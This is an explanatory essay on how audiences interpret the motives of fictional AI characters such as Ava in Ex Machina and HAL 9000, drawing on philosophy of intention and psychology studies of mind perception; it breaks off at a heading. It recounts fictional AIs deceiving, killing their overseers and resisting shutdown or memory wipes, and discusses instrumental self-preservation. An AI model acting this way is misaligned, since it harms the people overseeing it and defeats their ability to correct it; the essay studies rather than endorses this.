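# How audiences interpret the motives of AI characters, and what fiction contributes to public understanding of AI risk

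## What it means to ask what an artificial character wants

Robots, androids and thinking computers have been stock characters in plays, novels and films for about a century. Audiences attribute wishes and plans to them, take sides for or against them, and argue about their motives, much as they do with human characters. Many people also mention these characters when they talk about real artificial intelligence (AI), so an argument about a film can quickly become one about what real machines will do.

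Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) has provoked one such quarrel. A programmer named Caleb spends a week at the remote house of his employer, Nathan, who has built a humanoid robot, Ava, and keeps her locked up. Caleb's job is to judge whether she has a mind. He grows fond of her, discovers that Nathan plans to wipe her memory, and arranges for the doors to open. Ava kills Nathan with a knife, leaves Caleb trapped in the building, and goes to the city alone.

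Some viewers of *Ex Machina* see Ava as a murderous machine, and others see her as a prisoner escaping. In *Alex Garland talks Ex Machina*, Tangcay (2015) asked the director who the villain was and proposed Ava, "to some extent". Garland replied that for him she was the hero, a captive whose wish to get out was fair enough. Tangcay then suggested Nathan, and then Caleb. In *Ex Machina: Is it really about AI?* (2024), a post on an Emory University course blog, a viewer sympathized with Ava as the victim of two people who believed they owned her. Garland has often met the opposite response, and in Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending* he complains about people who assumed that Ava was "just a cold bad robot doing cold bad things".

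All of these people saw the same knife and locked door, but they disagree about what Ava wanted, partly because "want" can mean several different things.

### Goals, motives and intentions

Anyone who leaves a queen undefended against a chess program will lose her. The program's moves all tend towards checkmate, and a player who bears that in mind can predict them fairly well, an approach that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. Nobody need suppose that the program dislikes its opponent or enjoys winning. It has a goal all the same, if a goal is the outcome that an agent's behaviour is directed at, whether or not the agent feels anything about it. ("Agent" here means anything that acts, person or machine.)

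A motive is the reason an agent has for pursuing its goal, such as fear, hatred, loyalty or an instruction. Hardly anyone disputes that Ava's goal in *Ex Machina* is to get out of the building. She might pursue it because she is afraid of losing her memory, hates Nathan, or is curious about the busy street she has said she wants to see. She might also, as far as the film shows, feel none of this and pursue escape the way a chess program pursues checkmate. Viewers who call her cold and those who call her desperate agree about her goal but disagree about her motive.

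An intention is, roughly, what an agent means to bring about by acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's approach. People speak of intending to do something later, of doing something intentionally, and of the further intention with which they do it, and Anscombe looked for what connects these ways of speaking. She started from the question "Why?" On her account, an action is intentional when it makes sense to ask the agent that question and expect reasons in return. Speaks observes that someone who asks why a leaf fell off a tree doesn't want the leaf's reasons, whereas someone who asks why a man left his wife does want the man's.

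Anscombe's most famous example, from *Intention* (1957), bears directly on Ava. A man pumps water that he knows will poison the people who drink it. Asked about the poisoning, he says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. By Anscombe's test he pumps intentionally, but his answer doesn't give the kind of reason that would make the poisoning intentional too. He was not aiming at the deaths, though he is hardly innocent, since he knew about the poison and kept pumping. It also isn't obvious that we should take his word for it. Anscombe goes on to ask whether people can settle what their intentions are just by stating them, and Speaks adds that people who deceive themselves may act on purpose while holding false beliefs about why.

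The same question applies to Ava, who walks away from a locked door while Caleb pleads behind it. If she intends him to die there, she is murdering him. If she intends only to leave and does not care what happens to him, she resembles the man at the pump, and some viewers may find that more chilling than hatred. Asking her would not help much, because she has had strong reason to lie since the film began. Her stabbing of Nathan is easier to classify because it is plainly intentional, whatever her motive.

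Two further terms come from people who work on real AI systems. The first, misalignment, is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. For example, a navigation app that looks for the quickest route may send a driver down a farm track to save two minutes, when the driver wanted an easy journey home. The app does this without any ill will. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case described by a focus group participant. The participant thought a realistic AI catastrophe would look nothing like the ones in films. In their view, a machine that was very clever in one way and extremely stupid in another would turn the world to ash by accident, perhaps while "trying to optimize some product".

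An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Someone who wants to cook supper may try to reach the shop before it closes, but only because they need the ingredients. Similarly, a machine may act to stay switched on because it cannot finish its task if it is switched off. Viewers can easily take this for a fear of death, and in a given story it may well be, but the behaviour alone does not establish that.

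### Three questions that sound like one

Viewers of *Ex Machina* may explain in different ways why Ava left Caleb behind. One explanation is that she could not trust him, which concerns what is true in the story. Another is that Alex Garland, the film's writer and director, wanted a story about a prisoner freeing herself, which concerns what its makers meant. A third is that this is simply what a clever machine would do, which concerns what the story leads people to believe about real AI. These explanations don't contradict each other because they answer different questions.

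The film establishes that Nathan dies and Caleb cannot get out, but it is less clear whether Ava ever cared for Caleb. Nathan claims that she was pretending, but he is not a trustworthy witness. If Ava were a real person, there would be a fact about whether she cared, however hard it was to find. Speaks warns against confusing how we learn about a thing with what the thing is, and compares intentions with electrons. Physicists learn about electrons from the blips they cause on a measuring device, but an electron is not a blip. Ava, as a film character, has no hidden mind behind her words and movements that a better instrument could detect. The only facts about her are those the film makes true, and on some points it may not make anything true.

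Garland's view as director does not settle what Ava wants. He told Tangcay that he wrote the film on Ava's side from the start, even before she appears in the script, but in the same interview he calls the matter subjective and says that it depends on whose perspective the viewer chooses. He also credits much of the tension between Nathan and Caleb to the actors' interpretation of his words, and the people who made the film may not all have meant the same thing by it. A viewer can also know what a director meant and think him mistaken about his own work. *Ghosting In The Shell* (2021), an essay that treats *Ex Machina* as a film about the difficulties of digital communication, concedes that Garland might not agree with that interpretation, and finds even the authorial account of a critical character's motive "less than satisfactory".

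Conversations about fictional AI easily turn to real AI. On NPR's *Cineplexity* in September 2026, the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel said that the ending of *Ex Machina* makes viewers realise they "don't know what the AI has been thinking the entire time". He then turned to a recent hack at the company Hugging Face, in which some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated with one another and written messages that struck him as zany and weird, and he called it "sci-fi coming to life". His reading of the film is fair, and he may be right about the agents too, but the evidence for that has to come from the agents' own messages and conduct. The film can't provide any, because Garland was free to write Ava's last scene however he liked.

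Viewers can combine their answers to these questions in almost any way. One may accept that Ava acts in self-defence, know that Garland thinks of her as the hero, and still leave more nervous about AI. Another may think her a monster without changing any opinion about AI. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) made a related distinction in interviews with 60 students in Budapest. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what they actually expected. Many drew on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when imagining the worst. They thought milder versions of the same problems could be real, though they did not usually take the films as forecasts.

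### The works

*Ex Machina* belongs to a tradition that goes back at least to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers revolt against the humans who make them. The word "robot" comes from this play, as Pintér (2026), the second of the two Budapest interviewers, notes in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew and refuses to let an astronaut back on board. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), the computer network Skynet decides to exterminate humanity and sends a killer robot into the past to help. Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) is gentler, a love story between a lonely man and a talking operating system.

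### What counts as evidence

Close reading is the main tool for working out what is true in a story. A reader argues for an interpretation by going through the scenes in detail, and others can check it against the same scenes. Close readings are a poor guide to what audiences think, however. Geiger (2024), in *The Human Cage*, describes a "typical reading" of *Ex Machina* as a triumph over patriarchy before arguing that the film is a tragedy. The typical readers he has in mind are largely critics, and an essay cannot show how many ordinary cinemagoers agree with them. Interviews with directors and actors have a different weakness, which is that they record what people say they meant, often long after the reviews have come out. Garland spoke to Tangcay in December 2015, almost a year after the film's British release, when he had already heard many other people's opinions of Ava.

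Interviews let a researcher trace how a film leads a person to a belief. Vicsek and Pinter could compare what their students said about the influence of science fiction with how often the same students had brought up films unprompted. They could also see how films influenced people who said they disliked science fiction, as 45 of the 60 students did. They could not tell how common any of this is in the general population, because they spoke only to undergraduates, none of whom studied science or engineering.

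Surveys can do that, but they have trouble establishing causes. In the spring of 2020, Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States, in proportions close to the census for age, education and gender. People who thought that entertainment media depict AI realistically were about 1.3 times as likely as others to believe that AI could take over the world. Films may have persuaded them, or people who already expected a takeover may have found films like *The Terminator* realistic for that reason. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

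To separate them, a researcher needs an experiment. The simplest kind shows a film to one randomly chosen group and something else to another for comparison. Even then, the result may apply only to the hour after the film. Pintér describes a study by Kumar and Rukmini in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films, read an article about humans and robots, and then answered questions. Nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic, but Pintér complains that we can't know what the students thought beforehand.

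Few studies ask audiences what they thought a particular artificial character wanted. Most papers on science fiction and AI mention an influence on lay people, according to Pintér, but many study the films themselves or expert opinions. Studies of lay people tend to measure fear of AI or support for it, and we can infer little from a person's fear of robots about what she thought HAL wanted. Dorfling's master's dissertation, *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence* (2020), comes closer than most. It combines an analysis of two robot films, *I, Robot* (2004) and *Chappie* (2015), with a survey of people who watched them. The humanoid heroes affected viewers' attitudes immediately after the film, but not for long, and viewers mostly used the films to picture ideas about AI that they had picked up elsewhere.

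Sychev, Koval and Ushkin analysed 147 reviews of the television series *Westworld* that users had posted on the Russian film site Kinopoisk. No researcher had prompted these viewers, but people who write reviews are a keen minority, and the study kept only reviews that dealt with the idea behind the series. The evidence of how audiences interpret Ava, HAL and Skynet is mostly scattered essays, interviews and comment threads, so it helps to know how people read purposes into the behaviour of machines in general.

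## How people infer goals and feelings from a machine's behaviour

An object with no face or voice can still seem to people to want something if it moves in the right way. Two psychologists showed this in the 1940s with pieces of cardboard.

### Purpose in moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle opens and shuts like a door. The large triangle enters and leaves the rectangle, strikes the small triangle several times, and later follows the disc around inside. Eventually the small triangle and the disc leave the picture together, and the large triangle hits the rectangle until its walls break.

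Thirty-four of the women were asked only to write down what happened. Thirty-three of them described living beings, nearly always people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. The other woman described only geometric shapes until almost the end, when she wrote that "he", meaning the triangle, was moving rapidly about inside.

Heider and Simmel asked another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle in words such as aggressive, mean or bully, and 33 thought that the disc went into the house to hide or to get away from the fight. Because the instructions told the women to see the shapes as people, these figures can't show that people do so spontaneously, but they do show how closely people agree once they start. All 36 said that the triangles fight, but they gave different reasons. Half saw two men fighting over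 a woman, and 11 blamed the large triangle's bullying nature. One woman saw an angry mother punishing two children who had come home late, and another thought that the small triangle and the disc wanted back a house that the large triangle had taken from them. The women mostly agreed about the characters' goals, much as viewers of *Ex Machina* agree that Ava is trying to get out, but disagreed about their motives.

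Another 44 women saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories had far less in common. One wrote about a prisoner and his executioner, another about a couple quarrelling over their child. The shapes were the same, so the earlier agreement probably came from the order and timing of their movements.

Psychologists kept using the original black-and-white film for decades. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* revisited the question 75 years later with 32 new coloured animations and 66 viewers. A 2023 review, *When shapes are more than shapes*, reports that clips of 13 to 23 seconds can tell rich stories about much more than fighting.

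### The intentional stance

Heider and Simmel themselves wrote of shapes that "fight" and "chase" when they summarised their film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. Dennett's intentional stance is attractive for the same reason. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which people predict what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which they predict it from the job its maker gave it. People take the design stance when they trust an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside.

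An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that a thing is rational, then works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it could have noticed. The observer expects it to do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. With complicated machines there is often no practical alternative, since few people could predict a chess program's moves from its code. Film audiences have even less choice with Skynet, because it has no real program and they know only what the characters say about its design.

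People can attribute mental states to a machine without believing that it has them. Someone who says that a robot vacuum cleaner "wants" to get back to its charger may mean only that it will head that way. Thellman et al. (2026) distinguish between attributing a mental state to an animal, fictional character or robot and having a belief about whether anything real in the agent corresponds to that state. Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, argues for studying that belief directly during people's ordinary interactions with robots. In fiction, a viewer can be sure that Ava is afraid in the story while knowing that she doesn't exist.

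### Working backwards from actions to goals

Dennett's recipe leaves open how an observer should choose between several goals that would all make some sense of what a machine does. Psychologists have a formula for this, and they speak of inverse planning because it runs planning in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and arrives at actions, whereas an observer has the actions and is looking for the goal:

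P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability that the agent has a certain goal, given what it has done. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer works out the right-hand side for every goal she is considering, then scales the results to add up to one. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal. To estimate it, she has to assume something about how the agent plans, usually that it takes fairly efficient steps towards its goal. The prior, P(goal), is how probable the goal seemed before the agent acted.

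Suppose a household robot sets off down a corridor, and its owner thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it is going to its charger and a 0.2 chance that it is going to mop up a spill in the kitchen. The robot rolls past the charger. The chance of its doing so is perhaps 0.05 if it is going to charge and 0.6 if it is going to the spill. Multiplying each goal's initial probability by the matching figure gives 0.04 for the charger and 0.12 for the spill, so the owner should now put the chance that it is going to the spill at 0.12 out of 0.16, or 75 per cent. If the robot had been equally likely to pass the charger with either goal, she would have had no reason to change her original estimate. Film audiences are often in that position, because a machine that loves its owner may behave the same for most of the story as one that is deceiving him.

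The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested the idea on people in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Participants watched an animated agent move through simple mazes with obstacles and a few marked places that might be its goal. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal. The researchers ran several computer models built on the formula on the same paths and compared the results with the human ratings. The best models came close, but no single model was best throughout. A model in which the agent's goal was fixed did badly when the agent doubled back, because people readily inferred that the goal had changed. A model that allowed the goal to change did much better. In another of the three experiments, people also inferred that the agent was stopping somewhere on the way.

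The people in these experiments could see the possible goals, but a cinema audience has to think of them itself. A viewer who never thinks of a goal in effect gives it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. The formula also leaves out feelings. Even by applying it perfectly, the robot's owner could learn only that the robot is going to the spill, not whether the spill bothers it.

### Doing and feeling

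People judge what machines can feel separately from what they can do. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner surveyed people about the mental capacities of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers separated the characters on two dimensions, which Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*: agency, the capacity to make plans and carry them out, and experience, the capacity to have sensations and emotions. The robot came between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but was about level with a dead person on experience. According to an Econlib blog post (2017) on the original figures, experience explained 88 per cent of the variation and agency 8 per cent, so people distinguished the characters mostly by how much they thought each one could feel.

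A machine can score high on the ability to plan and very low on the capacity to feel, as does the "cold bad robot" that Garland complained about. Viewers who think of Ava as a prisoner may consider her just as cunning, but they credit her with far more feeling.

In a study of more current technology, Ladak and colleagues had 975 people in the United States rate a set of 26 AI systems, animals, objects and humans. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of them, and answered questions such as how far each could make plans and how far it could feel pain. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, got the highest agency rating of any AI, similar to a chicken's. The AI systems' ratings for experience were much lower. People thought ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, and even the highest-rated AI, a robot dog named Jennie, fell far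 below an ant. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, so people can evidently blame a machine without thinking that it felt anything.

In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found across eleven experiments that people attribute both agency and experience to a wide range of robots and AI programs. In a 2022 study, he and two colleagues had people rate the agency and experience of 24 characters, including humans, animals, inanimate objects, and both real and fictional robots. The robots as a group scored below the humans on both measures, but their scores varied considerably, even when the researchers excluded the fictional ones. Among the real machines, according to Ladak and colleagues, the humanlike robots Sophia and Atlas scored highest. The vacuum cleaner Roomba scored lowest on experience. Beam, a video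 screen on wheels, scored lowest on agency, and people rated all of the real machines below a frog on that measure.

A frog is far below the level of a young chimpanzee, where people had placed the robot of 2007. So how much mind people see in a robot depends on the robot, and perhaps on which other characters they compare it with.

Ratings of the 24 characters varied considerably with the age of the respondent. Jacobs and his colleagues suggest that a generational shift may be under way towards accepting that robots can both act and feel. They may be right, but because people were questioned at a single time, the difference could also reflect age itself, and the young may grow more sceptical as they get older.

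A robot's appearance also affects the kind of mind people see in it. The study *Wall-E vs. Terminator* found that people generally attributed more agency and experience to robots that looked more human. However, perceived experience levelled off once a robot looked moderately human, and perceived agency dipped at about 75 per cent human-likeness before recovering. Film-makers can make a robot look fully human by having an actor play it.

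### Who sees a mind, and when

People can differ in how much of a mind they see in the same machine. *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) offers an explanation that traces anthropomorphism to three factors.

One reason people attribute human goals and feelings to machines is what psychologists call elicited agent knowledge. People know more about human beings, and about themselves in particular, than about any other kind of agent, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things. They are more likely to do so if the thing looks or moves like a person, and less likely if they know how it works. An engineer who has built a walking robot, for example, can use knowledge of its mechanics to explain why it stumbles.

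Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. It can lead people to attribute moods to a car that starts only on some mornings, which they would be less likely to do if it started every day. By this reasoning, a film that keeps viewers unsure what a machine will do next should encourage them to look for a mind behind its behaviour, which may partly explain why suspense and talk of motives go together.

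The remaining factor, sociality motivation, is the wish for company. People who lack human contact are more inclined to find company elsewhere, like the lonely man in *Her*. Jacobs found some support for this with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Lonelier people attributed more experience to the models, though not more agency, and the strength of the link depended on how much people had used such systems before. That pattern makes sense if lonely people want a companion who feels more than one who is competent. It doesn't show that loneliness causes people to attribute experience to chatbots, since people who already believe that a chatbot has feelings may spend more time with it and less with friends.

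### Machines that suffer harm

In February 2015 people on Twitter protested about a video of someone kicking Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. Küster et al., in *I saw it on YouTube*, quote a viewer who had "felt sorry" for it because it looked so dog-like. The animal-rights group PETA said it wouldn't lose sleep over the incident, but added that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate.

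Harming a robot may make people think it has more of a mind. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* describes experiments by Ward, Olsen and Wegner in which people read about George, a "highly complex social robot". Those who read that a scientist had stabbed George with a scalpel attributed more mind to him. The usual explanation is that people expect a moral act to involve both someone who does it and someone who feels it. If a scientist appears to be doing something cruel and there is nobody else to feel it, people suppose that the robot does.

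Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, showed each of 253 people a picture of a human or robotic face, either intact or burned on one side. The picture also included a taser pointed at the face, to suggest malice, or a flower, to suggest kindness. People attributed more mind to the burned faces, largely because they saw pain there and felt sympathy. The choice of taser or flower had no such effect. Visible injury seems to matter more than the attacker's intention, which is a problem for a theory that starts with someone doing wrong.

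Being kind to a robot can also lead people to attribute feelings to it, but perhaps only if they are the ones being kind. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, gave 129 people a short story in Japanese about a relative's housework robot that breaks down. In some versions the reader repairs the robot or just moves it to the next room, and in others the relative does so while the reader watches. Readers who imagined repairing the robot thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it. For readers who only watched, the repair made no difference. Film audiences also only watch, so this result gives little reason to think that viewers credit Ava with more feeling when they see Caleb try to help her, unless they imagine themselves in his place.

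### Machines that do it

Science fiction often treats a machine's decision to hurt someone as the moment it becomes a person. The psychological theory of moral typecasting gives this some support. It holds that people see whoever performs a moral act, good or bad, as more capable of planning and acting. Research on dehumanisation suggests the opposite, since people tend to deny mental capacities to human offenders. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) tests the two predictions against each other in three experiments.

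In the first study, 125 people read about an old man who trips in front of a caregiver robot, which either attacks him or fails to support him. Readers attributed less agency and consciousness to the robot that attacked than to the one that failed to help, but about the same amount of experience to both. Half of the stories also described the robot's internal states, but this made no reliable difference. Readers rated even the attack as closer to accidental than intentional, with an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional).

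Swiderska and Küster then used pictures, showing 112 people a robot that was swinging a club at the old man, reaching out to him as he fell, or doing nothing in particular. The overall effect on the three measures of mind fell just short of statistical significance. The kind robot was rated higher for experience than the violent one (3.4 against 2.7 out of 7), but the violent robot scored no lower than the one that did nothing (2.4). Kindness seems to have raised the ratings, though this is uncertain because people may have taken the helpful robot's expression for fear on the man's behalf.

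In the last experiment, 129 people watched a short animation in which a robot or a human either kicks an old man in the back or runs over and kneels beside him as he falls. This time viewers rated the attacker lower than the helper on agency, experience and consciousness, and the difference was about as large for the human as for the robot. There was no neutral version, so the difference could again be due to the helper's kindness raising the ratings.

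Swiderska and Küster conclude that people dehumanise harmful robots in the same way as harmful people. Their results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that violence makes a robot seem to have more of a mind, since it did not in any of the three experiments. The evidence that violence makes a robot seem to have less of a mind is weaker, and comes mainly from comparing attacking with failing to help in the written stories.

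These findings are compatible with the ones about George, who was a victim. Most of the machines that audiences argue about are both victims and attackers. Ava is a captive who faces the loss of her memory, and then she kills. If the experiments carry over, viewers who focus on her captivity should see more feeling in her, while those who focus on the killing should, if anything, see less of a mind.

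### From short clips to a two-hour film

It is uncertain whether they carry over. Most of these experiments took a few minutes, and participants judged a robot from a paragraph, a picture or a brief animation.

*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020) found that a robot's description and behaviour can change how much of a mind people see in it, but that these effects may not hold when people meet the robot. In an online study, 77 people saw a picture of NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a description that made it sound either more or less as if it had a mind. On a five-point scale of perceived mind, NAO scored 2.79 with the first description and 2.14 with the second. Another 62 people watched videos of NAO playing a puzzle game. It scored 2.39 when it said "we", waved and looked up at its partner, and 1.79 when it did none of these. When 99 students at Uppsala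 University played the game with the robot in person, with both the description and the behaviour varied, each difference shrank to about 0.2 points and neither was statistically significant.

Wallkötter and colleagues suspect that people who meet a robot in person have so much other information that a single sentence or gesture has little influence. This explanation is plausible but tentative. They had not planned to compare online with live encounters, and the difference between the two was not itself statistically significant. The live participants were also students, whereas the online ones came from a paid panel, and 170 of the 232 people who completed the video survey had failed an attention check.

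Banks's *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* reports two online studies, with 422 and 400 participants, in which people who thought a humanoid robot on video had a mind also tended to think it moral and trustworthy. When 42 students met a robot or a human actor in person, these judgements of the robot were no longer linked. Several students mentioned the hiss of its air-driven muscles and its darting eyes. The sample was small and consisted mostly of information science students, but Banks also suggests that people may treat a robot on video as a character and have no such habit to rely on when they meet one in person.

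A robot in a film is a character on a screen, and the kind of screen may affect how people respond to it. *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution* (2024) compared people watching moving shapes on an ordinary display with people watching them in a virtual-reality headset, and the headset wearers formed stronger emotional connections with the shapes. Researchers disagree about how people respond to robots that are physically present. Some think people treat them as depictions of social agents, somewhat like puppets, while *People treat social robots as real social agents* (2023) argues that people respond to anything that moves and talks in front of them as an authentic agent with a mind.

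A film lasts far longer than a survey vignette, and it surrounds each action with dialogue, music, other characters' opinions and everything the machine has done so far. A single cue that shifts ratings by half a point in a five-minute survey may have no noticeable effect in a film, or it may have a larger one because the director can repeat it for two hours. Pausing *Ex Machina* every ten minutes to ask viewers what Ava wants, as Baker and his colleagues paused their maze animations, would test this better than another survey vignette.

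## How readers settle what a story leaves open: the case of HAL 9000

HAL 9000 kills four astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and no other character explains why. HAL gives Dave Bowman, the only survivor, a reason, but by then it is trying to keep him out of the ship. Viewers who want a fuller answer have to work it out, partly from sources outside the film.

Every story has gaps like this, because no text or film can mention everything about its characters. Shakespeare never says how many children Lady Macbeth had, for example, and the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff concluded that there is nothing to know. In *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan accepts this only for people who look at the play from outside, as something Shakespeare made. Someone absorbed in the play imagines a real woman, who must have had a definite number of children, and treats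 the number as missing information. Similarly, an absorbed viewer of *2001* will feel that HAL must have had a reason, even if Stanley Kubrick never settled on one.

### Rules for filling the gaps

Readers fill many gaps in a story without noticing. The Sherlock Holmes stories don't mention Holmes's liver, yet anyone who denied that he had one would be wrong. The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed a rule that explains why. He thought of a storyteller as someone who pretends to report known facts, and he considered the possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which somebody tells the same story and really is reporting known facts. Holmes has a liver in some of these worlds and runs on clockwork in others. Lewis's rule is to go by the worlds most like our own, and in those Holmes has a liver.

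He gave two versions of the rule, both of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019). Under the first, we compare the worlds where the story is known fact. A claim is true in the story if some such world where the claim is true differs less from the actual world than any where it is false. Holmes has a liver, for example, because a world where he lacked one would differ more from ours. The rule doesn't settle whether his liver is of average size, because neither answer brings the story's world closer to ours.

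Facts that the author didn't know are a problem for this version. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim by climbing down a bell-rope. Arthur Conan Doyle probably had in mind a species that can't climb ropes, in which case Holmes reached the wrong conclusion. Lewis's second version avoids this by measuring closeness from the overt beliefs of the community in which the story originated. A belief is overt if nearly all members of the community hold it, nearly all of them realise that the others hold it too, and so on up through further levels. Readers trusted Conan Doyle about the snake, so on this version Holmes is right. But the second version also has the odd implication that God exists in every Victorian novel that takes no position on the matter, because Victorian England was openly religious, and that women are inferior to men in many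 old novels whose plots have nothing to do with it.

Literary scholars call a similar idea minimal departure, a name Ryan (1980) gave it in *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure*. Readers assume that a fictional world is like the real one except where the story indicates otherwise. The reference article *Possible Worlds* gives the example of a reader who meets a winged horse and imagines an ordinary horse with wings added. Ryan thinks the principle mainly rules out interpretations. Readers may not base an interpretation of *Madame Bovary* on Charles Bovary having one leg, but they can imagine Emma with blue or brown eyes if the text doesn't specify the color.

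Readers also borrow from other stories. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis imagines a dragon named Scrulch, who breathes fire even if there is little about it in his own tale. Real animals would be a poor guide to what Scrulch can do, but readers can combine what they have learned from several storytellers.

### When the character is a computer

Minimal departure works well for Emma Bovary because readers know a lot about people. It even works for Gregor Samsa, the man who wakes up as an insect in Franz Kafka's "The Metamorphosis", because readers know that insects have six legs and can climb walls. In 1968 nobody had met a machine that could chat about its work, admire a sketch and read lips, so viewers had no such knowledge to apply to HAL.

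Both versions of Lewis's rule seem to leave open whether HAL is really afraid when Bowman disconnects it. On the first, a viewer has to compare worlds in which HAL feels fear with worlds in which it only produces the words. Which worlds are closer to ours depends on whether an actual machine built like HAL would feel anything, and the film reveals almost nothing about how HAL works. On the second, she needs a belief about thinking computers that nearly everyone shared in 1968, and the film suggests that there wasn't one. In it, a BBC presenter mentions experts who would rather say that HAL mimics the human brain, and Bowman doubts that anyone can truthfully say whether HAL has real feelings.

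Viewers rarely leave the question of HAL's motives open. Ryan argues that they have to assume non-human characters think basically as we do, even if the characters' goals and ideals differ from ours, because otherwise nobody could follow a plot about Martians or trolls. Friend (2017), in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, acknowledges that this assumption can seem rash. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* changes a great deal about the universe, yet the novel would make no sense to a reader who didn't explain its aliens by human psychology. She argues that readers begin with everything that is true in the real world and give up only what the work excludes, so a story's strange physics gives them no reason to give up ordinary psychology.

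Friend supports this with experiments on readers. In one, people read about Tom, who steals from the till in the shop where his friend Joe works and later learns that Joe has lost his job over it. They read a sentence about Tom's feelings more quickly if it mentioned guilt than if it mentioned an emotion that didn't fit, such as pride. The story hadn't said that Tom felt guilty, so readers had apparently supplied the guilt themselves. In another, people read chapters of Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*, in which time runs backwards, in a circle or not at all. Readers without literary training did no better than chance at judging what followed from these kinds of time.

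Neither experiment involved a machine, but they suggest that audiences will think of guilt or fear before considering whether a computer could have either, and that few people could reason for two hours about a mind unlike their own. Viewers may therefore have to rely on human psychology to follow HAL's story, even though it can lead them to the wrong interpretation. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a joke summary, describes HAL as a brilliant young computer who has missed a well-deserved promotion. The joke works because office resentment fits HAL's behaviour rather well, although nothing in the film supports it.

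A viewer can also attribute too little psychology to HAL. A reviewer on the website Mind Matters (2026) rejects the idea that HAL acts from something like guilt, because he or she can't see "a toaster forming a conscience", but can see a robot deciding which of its conflicting orders comes first. This reviewer is also following the principle of minimal departure, but models HAL on appliances instead of people. The principle doesn't settle whether HAL's resemblance to a person or to an appliance matters more.

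### What the film shows

The spaceship *Discovery* is travelling to Jupiter with Bowman and Frank Poole awake and three other astronauts in hibernation. HAL controls almost everything on board. In a television interview, it says that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake or distorted information.

Later, according to the dialogue in Filmsite's *2001*, HAL asks Bowman whether he is having second thoughts about the mission. It mentions the tight security before their departure and rumours of something dug up on the Moon. Bowman guesses that HAL is preparing a psychological report on the crew, and HAL agrees. It then breaks off to announce that the AE-35 unit, part of the ship's antenna, will fail within 72 hours.

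Bowman fetches the unit and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail. Mission Control reports that results from a twin computer on Earth indicate HAL has made an error, but HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them. They agree that they will have to disconnect HAL if the unit doesn't fail, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

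When Poole goes out to put the unit back, HAL uses a pod to kill him. It turns off the life support of the three sleeping men and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL piece by piece while it pleads with him. A recorded briefing then starts to play, and Bowman learns that the mission is following a radio signal from an alien monolith found on the Moon, and that HAL was the only one on board who knew.

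### Four explanations

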